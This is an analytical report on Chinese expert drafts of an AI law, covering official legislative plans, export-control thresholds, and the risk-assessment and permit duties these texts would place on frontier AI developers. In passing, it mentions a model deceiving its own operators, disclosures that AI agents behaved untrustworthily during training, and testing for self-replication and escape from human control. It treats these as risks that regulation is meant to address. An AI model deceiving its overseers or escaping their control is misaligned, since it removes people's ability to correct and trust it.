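# Safety and incident obligations for frontier AI developers in Chinese AI legislation drafts

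## The drafts and their legal status

China has no single statute on artificial intelligence. It governs the technology through general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and through ministry rules for particular services such as recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Since 2023, three groups of legal scholars have each drafted a complete AI statute and offered it to the legislature as advice. These expert drafts look like bills but have no legal force.

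Together, the two earlier drafts contain duties on risk assessment, human control of AI systems, safety incident reporting and ethics review. These duties would apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and often to many other firms. Most of the duties concern *anquan*, a Chinese word that covers both safety and security, so an *anquan* duty can concern a hacked server as well as a model that behaves dangerously. For this reason, DigiChina's translation of the oldest draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), often uses "safety/security".

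### How a Chinese law is made

Most bills first appear in an annual work plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues one, as does the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes laws between the full Congress's yearly sessions. The State Council's plan for 2026, which National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) gives in English, has two tiers of bills. The upper tier lists fourteen bills and names the ministry or other body that must draft each one. The lower tier is a longer list of bills in preparation and names no drafters.

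The fourteen included a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the Ministry of Public Security drafted. Justice Minister He Rong presented and explained it to the Standing Committee on the State Council's behalf on 25 August 2026, according to *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (Zhang and Peng, 2026). That was its first reading. The Standing Committee meets every two months, according to Xinhua's *China mulls amendments to Criminal Procedure Law to better protect rights* (2026), and bills return to it in amended versions. The August agenda included two bills in their third version and five in their second, according to People's Daily's *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026).

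A bill can pass quickly once its readings begin. The National Supervisory Commission submitted a bill against cross-border corruption in August, and the Standing Committee passed it at its next session, which closed on 6 November, according to Báo Mới's *Ủy ban Thường vụ Nhân đại Toàn quốc Trung Quốc thông qua*. If an AI law takes years, most of that time may well go into drafting before the first reading.

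An expert draft is not part of this sequence. No ministry has to read it, and nobody votes on it. The University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* describes such drafts as typical first steps towards legislation and says legislators have relied on them to varying degrees. It gives no examples, so it can't be used to estimate how likely legislators are to rely on any of the AI drafts.

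There is firmer evidence that experts can change single clauses of an official bill. When the Standing Committee was revising the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law, some of its members, along with local authorities and experts, asked for better safeguards against people using personal bankruptcy to escape their debts. Zhang and Peng report that the second version of the bill bars the debtors concerned from leaving the country without the court's permission. Scholars who have already drafted a full AI statute are well placed to give such advice, but only once a ministry has produced a bill.

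### The three expert drafts

The Model Law is the oldest of the drafts. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published version 1.0 in August 2023 as part of a project on AI ethics review and regulation. Some twenty scholars and experts with government research funding wrote version 2.0, which was published on 16 April 2024. They told the University of Cologne that the team included people from industry, government research institutes and international organisations, and that they had been in constant contact with regulators.

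Version 3.0, dated 28 June 2025, is the latest published version. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, keeps the basic design of requiring permits for a list of sensitive activities and lighter registration for others. Their summary also describes whistleblower protection, end-user rights, support for small firms, and a procedure for checking whether new and existing rules still fit the technology.

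Zhou Hui, who works on network and information law at the academy's Institute of Law, explained the purpose in a collection of signed essays on AI legislation (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, in *人工智能法*). He wanted a law that guards against the main risks and clears obstacles to the industry, with room for honest error. One measure he describes is a tax credit for companies that spend on the safety of their systems.

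The Scholars' Draft came out in March 2024. Seven universities wrote it jointly, and the drafting group included Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. Yang's essay in the same collection is mostly about safety, which he wanted included in the law's statement of purpose, principles and concrete duties. Zhang started from the view that China is ahead of most countries but still catching up with the leader. She argued for lighter duties on most firms and heavier ones only for what the draft calls critical AI.

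The Chinese subtitle of this text, 学者建议稿, means a draft proposed by scholars, but English readers can easily mistake the text for a government bill. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, introduces it as a preliminary draft of "China's proposed AI Law". It translates the subtitle as "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", as though officials had sent the text to scholars for comment.

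Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School and three institutes for legislation and digital law released version 1.0 of the Zhejiang Draft, the newest of the three drafts, in October 2026, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). No copy of the text had turned up in open sources by early November, so its wording and article numbers cannot yet be compared with the other two. Caixin's account leads with everyday disputes: whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is responsible for a language model's errors, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can gather evidence. Scholars interviewed by Caixin said the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. None of this shows what the draft would require of frontier developers.

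### Developers, providers and foundation models

A company's obligations depend on whether it is a developer or a provider. A developer researches, trains or builds an AI model or system, and a provider offers an AI product or service to other people. A firm that trains a large language model and runs a chatbot on it is both. A medical software company that rents access to the same model and sells hospitals an assistant built on it is also a provider, but it has little say over how the model came to behave as it does.

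The drafters separate the roles partly because of that imbalance. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology observed in Yang and colleagues that legislation tends to place responsibility on service providers, although they have weak control over the technology. Another contributor, Han Xuzhi, attributed the existing focus on services to the remit of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. He wanted the statute to cover AI from development through to use. Covering development is a large part of what a new law could change for a company that trains a powerful model and has not yet released it.

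The two earlier drafts describe developers differently. The Model Law refers to those who "research and develop" AI, the Scholars' Draft only to those who "develop" it. Han argued that the difference is important because a law covering pure research would require university laboratories to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality rules meant for companies with products to sell.

Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding tools, are trained on broad data and can be adapted by others to many tasks. The Model Law would place extra duties on foundation models and on AI on the "negative list" of activities that need a permit, its drafters told the University of Cologne. The Scholars' Draft classes foundation models above a certain level of capability as critical AI.

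### Where official legislation stands

In 2023 the State Council listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing for the Standing Committee. Its 2026 plan, published on 11 May, has no AI law in either tier. In the preface, the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (National Law Review's translation), but it does not name a bill or assign a ministry to draft one.

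The Standing Committee's plan, released the same day, is more cautious. It calls for the "relevant parties" to press ahead with research and drafting for projects on the healthy development of AI, with deliberation to be arranged as circumstances allow. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) quotes both plans in an interview with the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng, who explains that the Standing Committee has placed AI among its preparatory projects.

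Officials have since repeated the promise more strongly. On 31 July, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, spoke at a press conference that ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported under a headline about faster work on an "Artificial Intelligence Law". On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the commission, said the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation as the framework for the whole AI legal system. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), he also announced faster work on separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, along with safety standards and ethical guidelines for every stage of an AI system's life.

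Wang also promised sector-by-sector transition periods and supervised trial schemes, and told developers and operators to be open about risks and incidents, as Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reported. Neither report gives a date for a bill.

No official draft was known as of 6 November 2026. The Standing Committee met that week. Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京举行* (2026) led its report on the opening with bills on public-interest litigation and water. According to Báo Mới's account of the closing speech, the chairman, Zhao Leji, said the committee had considered ten bills and passed five. The only AI item he mentioned was an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the committee approved.

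On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026) notes that the court expressly based the guidance on the premise that China has no dedicated AI law. The guidance covers how judges should apply existing statutes to harm and infringement once a case reaches court.

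Experts have been publishing drafts for more than three years, but there is still no official bill. This is weak evidence about the drafts' influence, since ministry drafters may already be borrowing from them. It does show that a finished text by respected scholars hasn't been enough to determine when a bill is introduced.

### One law now, or sector rules first

The Model Law's drafters have argued since 2023 that China should legislate now. In an interview with the University of Cologne, they compared the existing rules to patches, each made for a particular problem, and their own draft to a tailored suit. They also said a single law would give companies and the public stable expectations. Zhou Hui's essay adds that ministry rules rank low in the hierarchy of Chinese law, which limits both their scope and the tools they can use.

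Companies also struggled to tell how the assessment of large models relates to ethics review, Cheng Ying reported, because the two partly overlap. She wanted one law to set up a unified system. She also cited a British government paper's finding that general-purpose models touch too many fields to fit within any single regulator's remit. This is probably the strongest of the arguments where frontier developers are concerned, because rules on medical software or self-driving cars are written around a particular use, while a foundation model has no single use.

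Zhi Zhenfeng would wait before passing a comprehensive AI law. He belongs to the same Institute of Law as Zhou Hui, so scholars at the academy that produced the Model Law disagree on the timing. In the interview with Legal Daily, he argued that China has done well with small, fast rules for specific problems. He thinks sector rules can be more exact because industries differ so much, and that they avoid "the excessive generality that often accompanies comprehensive legislation", as worded in the English extracts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). Court cases, local laws and pilot schemes would meanwhile provide experience for a national statute. He would have lawmakers write that statute once they understand how the technology develops, how industry uses it and how the present rules work in practice.

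The two camps' positions are closer than they look. Zhi wants to move the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from ministry regulations into higher-ranking law over the next three to five years, and so concedes Zhou Hui's complaint about rank. In the other camp, several contributors to Yang and colleagues expected a general law to be brief and deliberately leave gaps. Cheng Ying would have left self-driving cars and medical liability to separate statutes. Zheng Zhifeng, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, advised lawmakers to legislate on what is settled and leave other matters, such as property rights in data, to later laws.

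It is still disputed whether anyone knows enough to write rules that will last. In 2024 Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University thought so, because the risks were becoming stable and fell into recognisable types even as stronger generative systems arrived. That view has not held up well. By October 2026 Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a report in a state news magazine, was citing companies' recent disclosures that AI agents had behaved in untrustworthy ways during training. Such surprises could be a reason to wait, or a reason to have general duties in force before the next one. The commission plans to push the comprehensive law and the specific rules at the same time, which does not settle the question.

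Local governments are drafting more legislation of the kind Zhi wants to learn from. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first AI regulations in 2022. Both require advance assessments and risk warnings for high-risk applications, and disclosure and later checks for the rest. Liaowang reported a new wave in 2026. Drafts for Jiangsu province and for Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached first reading, Guangzhou's was about to have its third, and Hangzhou and Guangdong province had put theirs out for comment. Nearly all have the word "promotion" in their titles, but they also combine national requirements on model safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and the labelling of AI content. The Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou drafts would require generative AI providers to block illegal output, review content and set up an emergency response. Hangzhou's would also require algorithm suppliers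 to evaluate their algorithms for fairness and explainability, and to tell users about the algorithms' limits. These duties mostly concern services and their use, with little on the training of the most capable models. The people Liaowang interviewed thought national law was still needed on legal responsibility, citizens' rights and governance across regions.

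## Which developers and models are covered

Article 2 of both earlier expert drafts covers anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in China, and anyone abroad whose AI work could affect China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its people and organisations. A chatbot start-up, a hospital and a foreign laboratory could therefore all have duties. The heavier duties apply to a smaller group, which the Model Law identifies by a list of products and services and the Scholars' Draft by a definition of critical AI.

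### The Model Law's negative list

Version 1.0 of the Model Law requires a permit for AI products and services on a negative list. Under Article 23, in DigiChina's translation, the regulator is to weigh how much the AI matters to the economy and society, and how much harm would be done to national security, the public interest, the economic order or the rights of individuals and organisations if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained and used it. The article doesn't name any product or service that belongs on the list.

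Article 23 doesn't mention capability, computing power, number of users or parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model, a rough measure of its size). A regulator could still use any of them as evidence of importance.

The description of harm covers what people might do to a system or with it, which leaves a gap for frontier developers. The wording would easily cover a case where thieves copied a model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it) and used the model to write malware. It would fit less well if a model deceived its own operators without any outside interference. The regulator could list such a model because of its economic importance, but then the reason for the permit would have little to do with the danger.

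The National AI Office, which the Model Law would put in charge of AI, would take the lead in writing the list and updating it periodically. It could add a new kind of model without asking the legislature to amend the law, but a company couldn't tell from the statute alone whether it needs a permit. Article 24 adds to this difficulty by requiring the permit before research and development begins. Developers don't know exactly what a large model can do until they have trained it, so measurements of its capabilities would come too late to determine whether they need the first permit. The office would probably have to base the list on intended uses or planned size.

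The extra duties on foundation models are separate from the list, so a language model could be subject to them without needing a permit. Article 17 also provides for state support for innovation in foundation models and stronger legal protection for them, so the drafters evidently didn't consider foundation models inherently hazardous. Version 3.0 may word the criteria for the list differently.

### Critical AI in the Scholars' Draft

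Article 50 of the Scholars' Draft, in CSET's translation, counts AI as critical if it runs in critical information infrastructure, such as the systems behind power grids and banks, or if it significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity. Foundation models also count as critical once they reach "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". Other laws and administrative regulations may add cases.

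The draft gives no figures for that level. It is also unclear whether a foundation model must score highly on all three measures or a very high score on one is enough, so a huge model with few users may or may not count.

Regulators would have to supply the missing figures. Under Article 61, the oversight departments write the standards for grading AI and adjust them as technology, industries and uses change. Under Article 62, the state identifies critical AI and announces the results, and providers must register after they receive notice, so a company apparently wouldn't have to determine its own status. Adding a new class of critical AI, though, would require at least an administrative regulation, which the State Council issues.

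Article 59 of this draft divides AI regulation among State Council departments, each responsible for its own field, while a national coordination body guides the rules on grading and critical AI. This should work for hospital software, but a general language model doesn't belong to any particular department's field, a problem that Cheng Ying, one of the drafters, has pointed out.

Article 77 would also require developers of "general AI" to assess it regularly and report the results, even if their models are too small to be critical. Article 94 defines general AI as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" and uses in multiple fields, but sets no threshold for those capabilities. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with human-like abilities. CSET's translator chose "general AI" because the definition doesn't require any resemblance to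 human thought. On that reading, the models behind most current chatbots already qualify.

### Research, open source and small firms

Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft entirely exempts "AI scientific research activities" and "free and open-source AI" from the law, along with personal and family use. It defines none of these terms. Because the draft does not define when research becomes development, a company could describe training a new frontier model as research until it launches a product.

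"Open source" is just as loosely defined. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on China and technology, notes that most of China's leading AI companies publish their models' weights but keep the training data, data-processing pipelines and training code private. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, licences for such models also don't always allow users to modify and redistribute them freely. The exclusion could cover many of China's frontier models if publishing the weights is enough to qualify, but would cover very few if it isn't.

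Article 90 adds to the doubt because it exempts open-source foundation models from one form of shared liability, an exemption they wouldn't need if the law never applied to them. The exemption may be meant only for open-source models that companies charge for, but the text doesn't include that limit.

The Model Law is stricter on research because it covers research and development, and Han Xuzhi worried about what this would mean for university laboratories. Zhou and colleagues write that version 3.0 offers incentives for open source and brings its governance into the wider framework.

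The Scholars' Draft exempts no company because of its size. A ten-person company whose product significantly affects people's lives would still be a provider of critical AI. The draft does promise small firms access to public computing power and public data, and it tells regulators to consider a company's size when they set penalties. Its Article 41 also lets every developer and provider take cost into account when choosing safety measures. Version 3.0 of the Model Law offers small firms tax incentives and third-party evaluation systems.

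The Zhejiang Draft may go further in responding to complaints about the burdens on small firms, but Caixin's report doesn't describe any classes of AI or thresholds, or identify who could change them. The report uses the terms "AI operating entities" and "service providers", which may come from the draft or from the reporters.

### The numbers in the export-control proposal

Officials have been more precise about exports. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI, as KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reported. The ministries would ban the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law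 firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

- It took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is at a "global leading level", which means a place in the world's top ten.

Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions of the model, the source code and the methods for training it and running it efficiently.

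A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", the Chinese internet regulator's term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Offering such a model as a service would require a licence, whatever the model's size. The law firm describes two exceptions. One is for data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other is for models in which important data make up no more than 0.1% of the data used, provided that the developer takes security measures, the output doesn't reproduce the important data, and those data don't substantially improve core research capabilities in the field concerned. The proposal would ban models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category.

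The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combined two of these entries, describing a restriction on models trained on important data "and" containing at least 2 trillion parameters. On that reading, the size threshold would not cover a 3-trillion-parameter model trained without important data. The law firm, which worked from the ministries' announcement and its annex, treats the conditions as independent, as does ChinaTalk, and they are very probably correct.

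The three conditions cover very different numbers of models. No released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ training operations by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk, which cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that. Four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The counts differ because Chinese companies are short of computing power and often build models that activate only a small part of their network for any one task, so a model can be very large without using much computing power in training. The parameter test therefore suits Chinese models better, but developers choose the number of parameters and could avoid the test by keeping the count just below the threshold.

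The top-ten test is the hardest to predict. A model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and the proposal doesn't say whose rankings count. A fairly weak but popular model might need a licence. A model could also drop out of the top ten without any change in its abilities, because competitors had released better ones. More models will meet the fixed numerical thresholds over time. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, The Straits Times reported.

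The two ministries can change all of these tests. The Commerce Ministry promised reporters that it would remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. ITHome reproduced the ministry's answers in full in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

The ministries had apparently not adopted the proposal by mid-November. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), dated 20 November, still describes it as a proposal, but also treats the 15 November deadline for comments as upcoming, so the article may be older than its date. One part of the proposal has applied since 16 October and requires anyone exporting a technology on the proposed list to register first. This covers transfers of ownership abroad, licences for use abroad and changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control.

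None of these figures applies to the expert drafts, which cover how companies build and offer AI inside China as well as across its borders. But computing power and parameters are two of the three measures in Article 50 of the Scholars' Draft, and a regulator deciding what "a certain level" means might well start with 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property, so that number could be a poor guide to danger.

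| Category | What the test measures | Figures | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative list (Model Law 1.0) | Economic and social importance, likely harm | None | National AI Office |
| Critical AI (Scholars' Draft) | Field of use, effect on people's lives, or a foundation model's computing power, parameters and scale of use | None | Oversight departments for the levels; laws and administrative regulations for new classes |
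| General AI (Scholars' Draft) | Breadth of capability | None | The legislature |
| Zhejiang Draft | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Large models (export proposal) | Computing power, parameters or world ranking; training data in separate entries | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters, top ten | Ministries of Commerce and of Science and Technology |

### Three test cases

Suppose a company trains a very capable model and uses it only for its own research and programming. Keeping the model in-house would not exempt it from the Model Law's permit rule, which also covers research and development. But the negative list consists of products and services, and the company could argue that an internal tool is neither. Article 33's general duty of security testing would be harder to avoid, because it applies before a company puts AI "into use" as well as before it sells anything.

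The Scholars' Draft would constrain this company less. It requires an ordinary risk assessment before a company provides a product or service, which this company never does. The model might have enough computing power and parameters to count as critical, but its scale of use would be tiny, and the company could also claim the research exclusion. If that claim failed, the duties on developers of general AI would probably apply, because they don't depend on release. Under the export proposal, the company could use its model freely within China. Copying the model to its own servers abroad would count as an export, although the Commerce Ministry says an automatic licence could be available.

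If the company lets anyone download the weights for free, and weights alone count as open source, the Scholars' Draft would no longer apply to the model, however capable it was. That is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a developer can't recall weights once other people have copies. The exclusion wouldn't cover a software company that charged hospitals for a product built on the model, or the original developer if it sold access to a hosted version, because neither would be offering free AI.

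Article 2 of the Model Law, which sets its scope, has no exception for free models. If the National AI Office had listed this kind of model, the developer would have needed a permit before training it, though the open-source provisions in version 3.0 might soften that requirement. The export proposal excludes technology that is already public and would give new open-source releases an automatic licence, more or less on notification. The government would still know about these releases, which the exclusion in the Scholars' Draft doesn't ensure. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the ministries finish the rules.

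The third case is an AI agent, a system that plans a task and operates other software to carry it out. Suppose a start-up builds one on a large company's model and sells it to firms for booking freight. Under the Scholars' Draft, the start-up is the developer and provider of the agent, and the large company remains the developer and provider of the foundation model. The large company has the heavier duties if its model is critical. The start-up probably has only the ordinary duties, because its agent isn't a foundation model and booking freight doesn't normally threaten anyone's life, freedom or dignity. If the start-up sold the same agent to run part of a power grid, the agent would become critical because of its field of use.

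Article 90 requires the large company to sign an agreement with the start-up on permitted uses, restrictions, risk handling and liability. The agreement lets the two firms divide the work, but it doesn't make the agent critical. An agent in an everyday business could be dangerous because it combines a very capable model with access to many tools, and Article 50 has no test for that combination. The Model Law is more flexible, since the regulator could put certain agents on the negative list as products in their own right. The start-up would then need its own permit.

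The export proposal has separate entries for agents, covering abilities such as planning independently, dividing up tasks, working with other agents and operating computer systems. Jincheng Tongda & Neal report that the measures include accuracy and success rate. High-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems would fall under a ban. The Scholars' Draft, written in early 2024, has a rule for social media bots but none for agents.

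## Risk assessment and permits

The Model Law and the Scholars' Draft would both require companies to assess the risks of their AI, but only the Model Law would create a new permit. A company would need this permit before developing or offering anything on the negative list. Under Article 49 of the Scholars' Draft, companies would have to obtain any licence that another law or an administrative regulation requires.

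### The Model Law's permit procedure

Articles 24 to 32 of version 1.0, in DigiChina's translation, set out the procedure. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) and version 3.0 keep this basic design, but the conditions and time limits may have changed.

Developers and providers can both apply for a permit, but only if they are legal entities established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. A foreign laboratory would therefore need a Chinese subsidiary, and a researcher working alone couldn't apply. The applicant must have specialists in quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance. It also needs systems for managing quality, data security and ethics review, and technical measures that keep the AI "safe and controllable". Finally, it must have an emergency response mechanism and suitable premises, facilities and funding.

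The application must include evidence for most of this, along with a list of technical documents, daily records of the technical safeguards and a security assessment report. A developer would struggle to supply some of these before starting work, and might have to submit an assessment of its plans or of an earlier model.

The National AI Office then handles the application as follows:

1. It has 10 working days to check the papers. It can ask for corrections, and it treats the application as withdrawn if the company fails to make them without a good reason.
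2. It has 45 days from accepting the application to grant or refuse the permit. If it refuses, it must explain why in writing.
3. It can take another 10 days if the official in charge agrees, and must tell the company the reason.

The whole process could take about ten weeks, plus whatever time the company spends on corrections.

Each permit states its term and scope. The draft sets no standard term and lets companies apply for renewal six months before a permit expires. A company must apply again if it goes beyond this scope, or if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risks. Frontier developers may find this rule the hardest to follow, since they improve their models constantly. The draft doesn't specify how much the risk has to change, or whether a company may keep offering the old version while it waits.

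The office may suspend a permit if the company breaks the law and there is a major safety incident, or a series of incidents or penalties. It then sets a deadline for corrections. If the company misses the deadline, or has another incident or penalty after the suspension, the office may revoke the permit. A test that reveals a dangerous ability is not a ground for suspending a permit, although Article 54 allows the office to halt work it thinks may cause harm.

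Providers of products not on the list only have to register them within 10 working days after launch. The filing covers the field of use, the types of algorithm and the company's own safety assessment. If the papers are complete, the authority must issue a filing number within 30 working days. Article 45 gives it no power to refuse a complete filing because the product looks dangerous. The authority might have other means of stopping the product, since Article 52 requires a separate security review of any AI work that may affect national security.

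### What companies would have to assess

Under the Model Law, developers must identify and reduce risks throughout research and development, including design, data collection, training, model choice and testing. They must share their risk records with providers as far as trade secrets allow. Providers must assess risks before and during a product's use and keep the records for at least three years. They must also audit their data, models and output at least every two years. Companies on the negative list must carry out further safety evaluations during development and when they offer the product.

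These rules cover the whole life of a model, including the months before release, but give little detail about what an assessment should examine. Article 39 requires safety evaluations "in accordance with relevant national regulations", so a developer would have to look elsewhere to find out which tests to run.

Article 42 of the Scholars' Draft, in CSET's translation, is more specific. An assessment must examine:

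- possible bias or discrimination
- effects on the public interest and individual rights, and security risks
- whether the company has carried out any ethics review that the law requires
- whether its safeguards are lawful, effective and appropriate to the level of risk.

The company must carry out a risk assessment before it provides a product or service, and again after any significant change. It can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. It must keep the report for at least three years but doesn't have to send it to anyone.

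Critical AI needs at least one assessment a year, and the company must fix any problems and report to the oversight department. The company must also have a dedicated security unit and name a person responsible for protection. Under Article 62, regulators would regularly assess critical AI themselves or commission outside certification, and would carry out random inspections and tests.

Article 77 requires regular assessments of general AI "based on risks and system capabilities". Developers must also use value alignment, meaning methods that make a model's behaviour fit human values. Article 64 provides for a national evaluation platform with common datasets and standards, which companies could use for their own assessments. Common tests would make it easier for a regulator to compare companies' results.

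Neither draft requires companies to publish their assessments. The assessment duties in the Zhejiang Draft are not known.

### Extra duties for foundation model developers

Article 43 of the Model Law applies to every developer of a foundation model, whether or not the model needs a permit. The developer must set up a risk management system that can prevent, monitor and handle risks to national security, the public interest, individual rights and the economic order, and must also have systems for managing the model and its data.

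Other duties concern the companies that build on the model. The developer must write fair rules of use that define each party's obligations, help those companies comply with the law, and take measures such as cutting off service if they seriously violate it. A developer can cut off companies that buy access through its servers, but not those that run the model from downloaded weights.

The most unusual duty is to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. Outsiders could notice problems that managers would rather ignore, but the draft doesn't say who appoints them, what information they can see or whether they can stop a training run. Without access to information and the power to stop training, the body might only be able to comment on decisions after the company has made them. The developer must also publish a social responsibility report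 every year.

### What public AI services must already do

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before launch, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues. They must show that their models uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, respect people's rights and are adequately transparent and reliable.

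A national standard issued in April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into tests. It lists 31 types of risk, sets numerical thresholds for evaluations, and covers training data and monitoring after launch. It is a recommended standard, so companies don't strictly have to follow it. But Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that following such a standard can create a presumption that a company has complied with the law, or give it useful evidence in a dispute. They cite a count of 2,579 registered algorithms and services in August 2024, 188 of them in the generative AI category.

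The Model Law would be stricter than these rules for a chatbot on the negative list. Taken alone, it would be more lenient for an unlisted chatbot, which a company could launch first and file for afterwards. But the existing check would probably still apply, because the Model Law leaves safety evaluations to national regulations. The Scholars' Draft also preserves registration duties in other laws, so either draft could add new paperwork without removing any.

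| Rules | When the company must assess | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model Law 1.0, unlisted products | During development, before launch and during use | The authority, in a filing after launch |
| Model Law 1.0, negative list | As above, and for the permit application | National AI Office |
| Scholars' Draft, ordinary AI | Before launch and after significant changes | Nobody, unless a regulator asks |
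| Scholars' Draft, critical AI | As above, and at least once a year | Oversight department |
| Scholars' Draft, general AI | Regularly | Oversight department |
| Interim Measures, public services | Before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The drafts would add most to existing rules for models that a company trains but never offers to the public, because the Interim Measures don't cover them. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, applies more broadly. It calls for closer monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety oversight, according to People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*.

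### Tests for catastrophic risks

Neither version 1.0 of the Model Law nor the Scholars' Draft requires a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or escape human control. Zhang and colleagues found that existing rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

Regulators could still introduce such tests under either draft. Article 43 of the Model Law covers risks to national security, and "national regulations" could specify the tests. Article 77 of the Scholars' Draft would be a better basis for them, because it ties assessments to what a system can do. But the exemptions for research and free open-source AI could let a developer avoid it.

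China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses the spread of nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, as well as loss of human control. TC260, a national standards committee, published it with China's computer emergency response centre. The framework is non-binding guidance.

Chinese institutions have also shown they can do some of the testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could obtain complete attack code.

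In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework with two kinds of threshold. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight before work continues, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. For biological risks, the framework recommends question sets such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which test knowledge relevant to dangerous biology and laboratory work.

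Voluntary promises have given outsiders little to check. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies promised to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 update added stronger assessment of misuse in frontier fields. But a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but didn't publish the findings. A regulator can't rely on results it hasn't seen, even if some companies are doing more than they disclose.

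### The argument over permits

The argument for requiring permits depends on four claims:

- Some AI work could cause harm that nobody can reverse.
- Companies won't always hold back on their own.
- A regulator can identify the dangerous work before it begins.
- A regulator can tell from an application whether the company will do the work safely.

If all of these are true, it makes sense to check companies in advance rather than wait to punish them afterwards. A short negative list would also limit the burden, because most companies would only have to register.

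Some harm is irreversible. If a model can help people make weapons, fining its developer won't retrieve copies of its weights. There is also good reason to doubt that companies will restrain themselves. Zhou Hui's *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024) lists several obstacles to self-governance by foundation model companies, including too little computing power for testing, the difficulty of assessing risks and the companies' own interests. Zhou still wanted the companies to do much of the governance work, under more pressure and with better incentives.

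Identifying dangerous work in advance is harder, since nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained. The Shanghai framework suggests predicting them from scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. These predictions could help the National AI Office decide which training plans to examine, but a forecast of general performance may miss a particular dangerous skill.

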